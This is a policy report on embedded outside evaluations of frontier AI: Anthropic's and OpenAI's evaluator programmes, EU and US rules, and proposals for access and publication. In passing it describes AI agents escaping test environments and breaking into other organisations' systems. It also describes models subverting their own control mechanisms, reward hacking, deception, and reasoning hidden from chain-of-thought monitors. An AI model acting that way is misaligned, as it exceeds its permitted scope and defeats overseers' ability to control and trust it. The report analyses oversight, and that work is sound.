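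One person told Reuters that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR's team of six access similar to an employee's. The team also has company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

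Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information. This should make silence from METR fairly informative. Excluding model architecture could still matter, for instance if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make monitors that read the chain of thought less reliable.

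METR is the only organisation in the third and highest of Anthropic's tiers. Evaluators in the second tier get less access than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

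Anthropic says it needs approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. It will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an evaluator can protect secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable while the company can block its report.

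Anthropic's third evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Its work is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. In September, Anthropic said the details of access and reporting were still being worked out. Faculty is a paid evaluator, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and Infobae's account of Anthropic's post adds that they should be financially and operationally independent of that company. How independent Faculty is depends on how much Accenture earns from Anthropic and whether Faculty's evaluators benefit from that income.

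The company compares its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fails on one important point, because a bank does not choose its examiners or decide which of them may publish. It also raises the question of whether the team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some things unreviewed. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both were commenting on the announcement, before METR had published anything from its new position.

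### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations. The organisations receive access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use. Depending on the evaluation, these may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ considerably from one organisation to another.

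A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four things to examine:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert these controls
- whether evaluations can bring such behaviour out
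- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

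Its rules on interviews are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This prevents rumours from appearing as findings. But if employees' accounts are the only evidence of a problem, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined and how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the employees said.

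METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model may find unintended ways to earn the reward. METR will use checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within this scope, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet decided what it will cover.

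Transluce will spend six weeks on a pilot review of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. It wants to know how well these tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee.

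Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor OpenAI's training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but even an independently owned firm is poorly placed to judge how well a developer's fixes work if it helped to make them.

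| Evaluator and developer | Task | Mainly concerns | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment, practice and AI research capability | Six people, with no access to model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Capability | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, intended behaviour | Capability and alignment | More limited access and publication rights than METR's |
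| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their controls | Alignment | Cannot publish what employees say without confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Alignment | Other training runs are outside the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Alignment and practice | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Alignment | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

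The four OpenAI pilots will add little to what outsiders know about biological or cyber uplift, because none is mainly about what a model could help someone do. OpenAI has used other arrangements to study that. For GPT-5, it coordinated outside tests of long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, alongside tests for scheming and deception.

Embedded evaluators have good reason to concentrate on alignment and company practice. They can test many capabilities through an API, but they can't use one to find out how a company supervises its own AI agents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) makes this argument and recommends starting with monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment. It also recommends that such assessments run continuously, whereas Transluce's first one lasts six weeks.

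Capability evaluators could still benefit from working inside a company, where they could see unpublished test results and the strongest internal model. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest example, because it includes reviewing how far the company's models can automate research.

These programmes have produced few findings so far. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so it is a weak test of that arrangement. Transluce's staff were due to start at OpenAI in early December, so their six weeks should end in mid-January 2027.

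### The gap from September's promise

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The clearest evidence that the pilots fall short comes from Transluce, a participant, which writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "the assessors have very narrow scopes to their access." Only two of the four evaluators appear to be allowed to talk to employees, she says, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes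 the programme, calls the partners credible and hopes the pilots will lead to something broader.

Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But the restrictions it describes largely match the published terms, so readers can accept its description without assuming it is impartial.

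OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. A follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, is meant to last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but not why they offer less than Altman promised, since Anthropic had given METR something much closer to employee access a month earlier, when there were no standards either.

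The comparison does not entirely favour Anthropic. The company has given that access to only one organisation, and it can still refuse to let SecureBio publish a critical review, whereas OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) was published nearly seven weeks before the pilot was announced. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions, a problem that better publication terms would not solve.

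### The dismissed researchers

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn also objected to the terms. All three were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The researchers see the pilots as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote about seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal. Balesni had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all when Altman had already made his commitment publicly. The three know the company from the inside, which makes their account of the negotiations valuable,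 but they are also in dispute with a former employer. Their criticism of the pilots could be right even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them.

The dismissals may affect the evaluations whichever side is right. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may say less, especially if they are unsure what they are allowed to share. thezvi calls this a potential chilling effect, and nobody has measured it. Apollo's rules could make the effect worse, because if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The company would probably learn who had come forward.

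## What do current laws, codes and agreements require?

Anthropic and OpenAI could set the terms of their pilots because they had invited the evaluators. A law or binding code can take some of those terms out of a developer's control. How much it changes depends on which models it covers, whether it requires outside evaluation, what access it gives the evaluator, who chooses the evaluator, and what the public can read.

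### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

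The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the experts who led its drafting. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Before a signatory puts a covered model on the market, it must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, independent outside evaluators must test the model for each risk, in addition to the company's own staff.

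The first exception applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It may go ahead without an evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may need this exception fairly often because qualified evaluators are scarce. The company itself judges how much the missing evidence matters.

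The second covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify for a given risk, the new model must create no materially different harm scenarios, score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. A model can therefore be exempt from outside testing for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

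A reference model must either have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. An older model can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as there is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Few new flagship models will score as low as a model from mid-2025, so the exemption is probably most useful for smaller models and minor updates. A company can't use a rival's closed model as its reference, because it needs enough information, including the weights, to assess that model fully.

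The benchmark condition is the weakest part of this exemption. Suppose the reference model and the new model each answer half of 300 questions correctly. If the two scores are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so the new model could be noticeably better despite the equal scores. The Code calls for a safety margin to cover such errors but doesn't specify its size. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to uplift, so a model could meet the condition and still help users more than the reference model does.

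### What evaluators receive under the Code

The Code entitles outside evaluators to "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, token probabilities, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed are one interpretation of "appropriate". A developer could interpret it more narrowly, and the Code also requires developers to consider the security risks of deeper access.

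Evaluators should also get enough computing power to repeat runs, and relevant information about the training data, the system prompt and earlier test results. The company may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's outputs without their permission.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, but this does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and Anthropic may rely on a different evaluation to comply. A laboratory trial as long as Active Site's would need more than 20 business days.

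The Code also requires evaluators to elicit a model's capabilities at least as skillfully as the people who might misuse it, using methods such as fine-tuning and better tools.

The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The evaluator must have relevant expertise and good information security, and must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. The Code does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent. The Commission has consulted experts on more detailed requirements for independence and qualifications.

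### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

A signatory normally has to give the AI Office an unredacted report on the model by the day of its launch. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access that outside evaluators received. It must also compare the risks the model poses with safeguards in place to the risks it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. The signatory attaches the evaluators' own reports as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow.

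The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Signatories need only publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. They need not publish a summary at all for a model that counts as similarly safe. The AI Office could therefore know that an evaluator had only a week with a model, while readers of the public summary do not.

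After launch, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code shows a second set of duties. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards
- the chain of thought of both, where available

They must publish the criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Their disclosure procedures may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days, except in special cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These terms are better for evaluators than an agreement that lets the developer refuse publication altogether. But models that count as similarly safe are exempt here too, and the company decides how many evaluators are "adequate".

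Neither set of duties gives outsiders much access to a company's unreleased models. The Code does apply during development, when signatories must run lighter tests and may keep using a model only if they consider its risks acceptable. But the company can run these tests and judge the risks itself. Outside evaluators become involved at the full assessment, which the company must complete before release but need not start earlier unless its own findings lead it to. A developer could therefore use a very capable model internally for months without any outsider testing it.

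### The Commission's power to test models itself

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not its developer signed the Code. It can do so to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. Article 92 does not require the Commission to test any model, so a developer can release one that the Commission has never evaluated.

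The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees may use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. These are the most the Commission can demand, and it will not need all of them each time, because the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

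The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, selecting them through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. The developer may object that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. When the Commission judges independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, as well as any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

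That last condition may be awkward to apply, because the organisations with the most experience of testing unreleased models gained it through agreements with the developers. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but does not automatically exclude anyone who has one. If the Commission applied the condition strictly, its experts would be more independent, but it might lose some of the best qualified.

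Article 92 does not require publication of the results, so its main value to the public is that a regulator with enforcement powers could act on them. Developers that refuse access or give misleading information face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily stop a model from going on the market if it finds an apparent breach.

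### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August and the regulation on evaluations on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Code had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

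On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. In others, the office asked leading developers about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

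Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that all the companies had replied and that her staff were analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the AI Act requires outside testing of very capable models. This is somewhat too strong, because the Act makes evaluation compulsory but the detailed requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code, which is voluntary and has exceptions.

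In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and on 6 November it sent more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

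In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It had therefore not used Article 92 to test either company's models over these incidents.

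It is also disputed whether the Act applies to them. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach for this reason. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official replied that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and this affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

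If the exemption covers such incidents, the Commission will have little power over models before release, even when those models harm outsiders. If it does not, developers will have a stronger reason to let outside evaluators test their internal models early.

### An audit of a policy is not a test of a model

Many American measures rely on published safety policies and audits. An audit can check whether a company kept the commitments in its policy, such as running certain tests, getting a senior manager's approval and recording the decision. A company can pass such an audit even if a capability evaluation would show that its model is dangerous.

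Suppose a policy requires ten attempts at a dangerous task before each launch and treats ten failures as a pass. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all ten. If it does, an auditor who checks the tests and records would correctly report that the company had followed its policy. Someone would have to test the model more thoroughly to discover the capability. A company can also break its policy by skipping a promised test of a model that turns out to be harmless.

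Audits can find things that a capability evaluation would miss. An auditor with access to records and employees may be able to tell whether the company ignored an earlier warning or let staff use the model before the promised checks, which an evaluator can't learn through an API.

The EU Code calls for outsiders to test models, but signatories review their own compliance with their safety policies at least once a year after a model's launch.

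### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

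The law does not require outside evaluation or entitle evaluators to any access, so a company can comply by stating that no outsider took part. A developer that wants an evaluation chooses the evaluator. A company that redacts trade secrets or security details must tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but that information comes from the developers themselves.

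New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same approach. It requires developers to publish frameworks but does not require an outside test of each model.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These could improve on California's approach by having someone outside the company check its claims, but they are no substitute for testing each new model. Developers release models so often that an annual auditor will see most of them only after launch. The auditor will also learn what the models can do only if the audit includes new tests or the company's own tests were good.

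Two California bills, in their 2025 forms, dealt with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from private organisations, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Rules like these could make audits more trustworthy, but they do not require a developer to have any particular model tested.

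The proposed federal FRONTIER Act imposes no duties unless it becomes law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which is already in place but voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, though a signatory that breaks its promises may suffer politically or lose customers. Appointing an external auditor does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will test its models.

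### The government institutes' agreements

The American centre, CAISI, and UK AISI test what models can do. Their access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to take part, and if it does take part, the two sides agree on which versions the institute gets and for how long. The institutes are financially independent of the developers, who cannot replace them with a more lenient government. But the EU Code's drafters point out that UK AISI has no regulation to enforce.

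UK AISI has published detailed results for several models, but the American centre no longer publishes its research. An agreement can therefore improve a developer's safeguards or inform a government without giving anyone else evidence about the model.

Both institutes can test released models without an agreement, as they did with Chinese open-weight models. They have produced some of the few published comparisons between developers this way.

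### Evidence across developers and from uplift trials

The EU Code lists human uplift studies as one example of an evaluation method, alongside others such as benchmarks and red teaming. A signatory must use methods that suit the risk and are at least state of the art. The AI Office could argue that this means an uplift trial for some biological risks, but the Code does not explicitly require one. A developer can therefore comply without measuring how much its model helps people.

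The Code does not require outside evaluators to test several developers' models either. Companies must gather general information about each risk, which can include the capabilities of other models on the market, and the Code encourages them to share evaluation methods. But each company still reports on its own models, as it does under California's law.

The AI Office can better compare companies, because it should receive unredacted reports from every signatory with a covered model. But the scores will be hard to compare if different evaluators produced them. To avoid this, the Commission could use Article 92 to have the same experts run the same tests on several companies' models, if it can justify an evaluation of each one.

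The table compares the main rules on outside evaluation.

| Instrument | Models covered | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Access owed | Who chooses the evaluator | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Yes, unless the model is similarly safe or the company can't find an evaluator | "Adequate" access, with at least 20 business days given as an example | Developer | A summary, where necessary. The AI Office gets the full report |
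| EU Code, after release | The same, once on the market | The company must offer access, unless the model is similarly safe | Most capable released version, version with fewest safeguards, chain of thought | Developer, using published criteria | Evaluators' findings, which the company can normally delay by no more than 30 business days |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Any general-purpose model to check compliance, and those with systemic risk to investigate it | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to employee level | Commission | No duty to publish |
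| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on large developers | No | None | Developer | Safety framework, risk summaries and the extent of outside involvement |
| CAISSI and UK AISI agreements | Those the developer agrees to share | No | Whatever the two sides agree | Developer decides whether to work with the institute | Varies |

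## What should evaluation governance require?

Under existing rules, developers still decide most of the terms on which outsiders test their models. Evaluators, companies and governments have all proposed terms. They largely agree that an evaluation report should disclose how the evaluators worked. They disagree most about who decides how much access an evaluator gets and when it can publish.

### The main proposals

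AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for evaluations and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In every assessment, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1. STREAM, by contrast, is the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. METR, whose staff contributed to both standards, describes STREAM as a list of what companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous. A company could follow it without letting any outsider test its model.

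A much more ambitious plan comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and to examine its models, security and decision-making together. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
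- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers more of the company.
- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These assurance levels differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels (AL1 to AL3), which describe what an evaluator receives. An evaluator with deep access to one model could still give little assurance about the company. Some contributors to the Brundage paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted its recommendations.

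In its guidance *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes its members' practices but does not present them as a standard. Members use outsiders to confirm their own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise they lack. The companies choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how to design and report tests. In September, OpenAI added a document on what outsiders should examine, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes it. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, are central to the document. Outsiders would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions.

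Ten governments and bodies, including the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluation institutes. Its July 2026 *Best Practice* covers automated tests but not uplift studies, tests of safeguards or tests of what models tend to do. It therefore gives new evaluators the most help with the cheapest kind of evaluation.

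METR asked for the deepest access, proposing in October 2026 that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee working on similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. According to thezvi, METR also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example.

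### A stated rule for choosing models

Anyone who can choose which results to report can mislead readers without falsifying anything. Suppose a company has five models that each succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time, and an evaluator runs each model ten times. Each model has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 88%. The company could then truthfully report only that model's ten failures out of ten.

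To prevent this, the evaluator can publish a rule before it sees any results, such as "the highest-scoring model that each of these four companies has on sale on 1 March". The international network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments and draft their reports before they start working with a model. A rule is easy to write, but following it can be expensive if it commits the evaluator to testing models that turn out to be uninteresting.

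A rule for selecting models can let the evaluator change its selection if it publishes the reason before testing the new model and still reports the results it already has. Developers could object to a more rigid rule because nobody can predict releases well enough to write a good one. An evaluator might spend its budget on the planned models a week before a more dangerous one appears. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for testing when the results will be most informative reflects a similar concern.

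The rule for which models to test should follow from the decision the evaluation will inform. UK AISI summarises advice from France's evaluation institute that evaluators with few resources should settle this first. If a government wants to know what customers can do with AI, testing only products on sale is appropriate. That would be a mistake when assessing the risk of theft, because the most valuable model to steal may not be on sale.

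### Access that fits the claim

OpenAI distinguishes three claims that an evaluation can support, and recommends a different set-up for each.

| Claim | Set-up | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task | The strongest credible combination of tools, prompts and budget | Why the set-up is a fair stand-in for a capable user |
| Model A does better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared software or a set of software chosen in advance | The software, costs and known limitations |
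| The safeguards are good enough | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | Which safeguards were on, how the attack worked and how much effort it took |

Matching the test set-up to the claim keeps evaluators from underestimating a model because the test was too limited. When UK AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that a score that is still rising at the highest budget is a lower bound and should be reported as one. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. Even at a 5% success rate, if each attempt costs $100, an attacker who can recognise success will spend $2,000 on average, which is little to pay for access to a company's network.

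OpenAI's guidance is strongest on the software around the model. Under the guidance, evaluators should test OpenAI's models at least once with Codex, the company's coding agent, and should get intermediate records such as reasoning where they need these to look for deception. The guidance does not settle when an evaluator should be able to fine-tune a model or inspect its internals. These kinds of access burden the developer more because they can create security risks and take up staff time.

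A developer may reasonably refuse access that would endanger its model. An access requirement can allow this if evaluators limit their claims to what their access supports. For example, evaluators who can test only the public product would make claims about that product alone. This gives a developer that wants a stronger conclusion a reason to provide the access needed to support it.

Proposals differ on whether every evaluator should get the same minimum access or access should grow with the risk. AEF-1 leans towards a minimum and says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The Frontier Model Forum prefers to adjust the depth of the evaluation to the model. It thinks confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need outsiders to apply their own methods.

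Scaling evaluation to risk saves effort, but someone, usually the developer, has to judge how dangerous a model is before the evaluation that is meant to find out. Greater risk also has not reliably brought more time for evaluation. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days of pre-release access to Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, reduced the scope of its work, and then received four days.

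The two approaches can be combined. Evaluators could get a minimum level of access to every new leading model, including 20 business days for testing, a version without safeguards and enough usage to repeat tests. If their early results were worrying, they would automatically get deeper access. The developer would still have a say in how to provide that access safely, but evaluators would no longer depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk to get it.

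### Several developers for general claims

A requirement to test several developers' models is meant to stop people from treating one product's result as a finding about AI in general. It should apply to the claims evaluators make rather than to individual developers, because no developer can give access to its competitors' systems. The main drawback is that it requires more participants, agreements and staff time.

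None of these proposals makes this a central requirement, although some would make comparisons fairer. The international network wants evaluators to score every model's answers the same way but lets them adapt the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. OpenAI thinks software tailored to each model and task would be ideal for drawing out ability but is currently impractical. An evaluator who follows either approach should be able to separate differences in scoring from differences between models, but differences in how well the software suits each model are harder to remove.

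A strict rule could discourage small teams, which may only be able to afford to test one model. These teams should still run their trials, because other researchers can later combine the results with trials of other models. A team would only have to name the model in its paper's title and conclusion. Funders and governments that want a general answer should pay for testing the extra models.

### Publication without the developer's veto

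If a developer can block a report, readers can't tell whether a missing report means the evaluators found no problems. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without giving them undue influence over the conclusions. The public could get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version.

Some results are dangerous to publish, no matter who decides. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes separate rules for biological information that should be public, shared with trusted experts, or kept private. Information would move to a wider audience only when there was high confidence that this would cause no harm. Canada's AI safety institute instead argues for as much transparency as possible, except for material such as hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards.

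When people are unsure whether material is safe to publish, the companies' approach keeps it private. That is sensible for a laboratory method but too restrictive for the finding that a model can supply one. An evaluator can usually publish that "the model gave expert-level help with a restricted procedure" and withhold the procedure. It can also state how many tasks it used and how experts graded the answers. If the evaluator and developer disagree about a passage, someone other than the developer should decide, such as a regulator or an expert both accepted before the work began.

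Constantin reports that OpenAI's September principles would give developers time to act on findings before publication and let them request redactions. This is clearly right for a working jailbreak, because publishing it immediately would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding about a company's conduct, such as ignoring a warning, because the company can't undo what it did and a long delay mainly protects it.

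A repair period with no end date works much like a veto on publication, so the contract should set a deadline. The EU Code's limit of 30 business days for research on released models could serve as a starting point. Evaluators should be able to publish earlier if the developer finishes the repair or if people need a warning to protect themselves. They should also report the original result alongside any result from the repaired version. If they have not tested the repair, they should say that the claim of a fix comes only from the developer.

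### Disclosure of what the evaluators had

Disclosure is the easiest of the five requirements to meet, since evaluators should already have most of the information in their records. The international network asks them to record the model version, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and who hosted the model. The host can matter because providers sometimes run the same model with different limits or compress it to save computing power. Two teams that tested the same open-weight model through different hosts may therefore have tested systems with different abilities.

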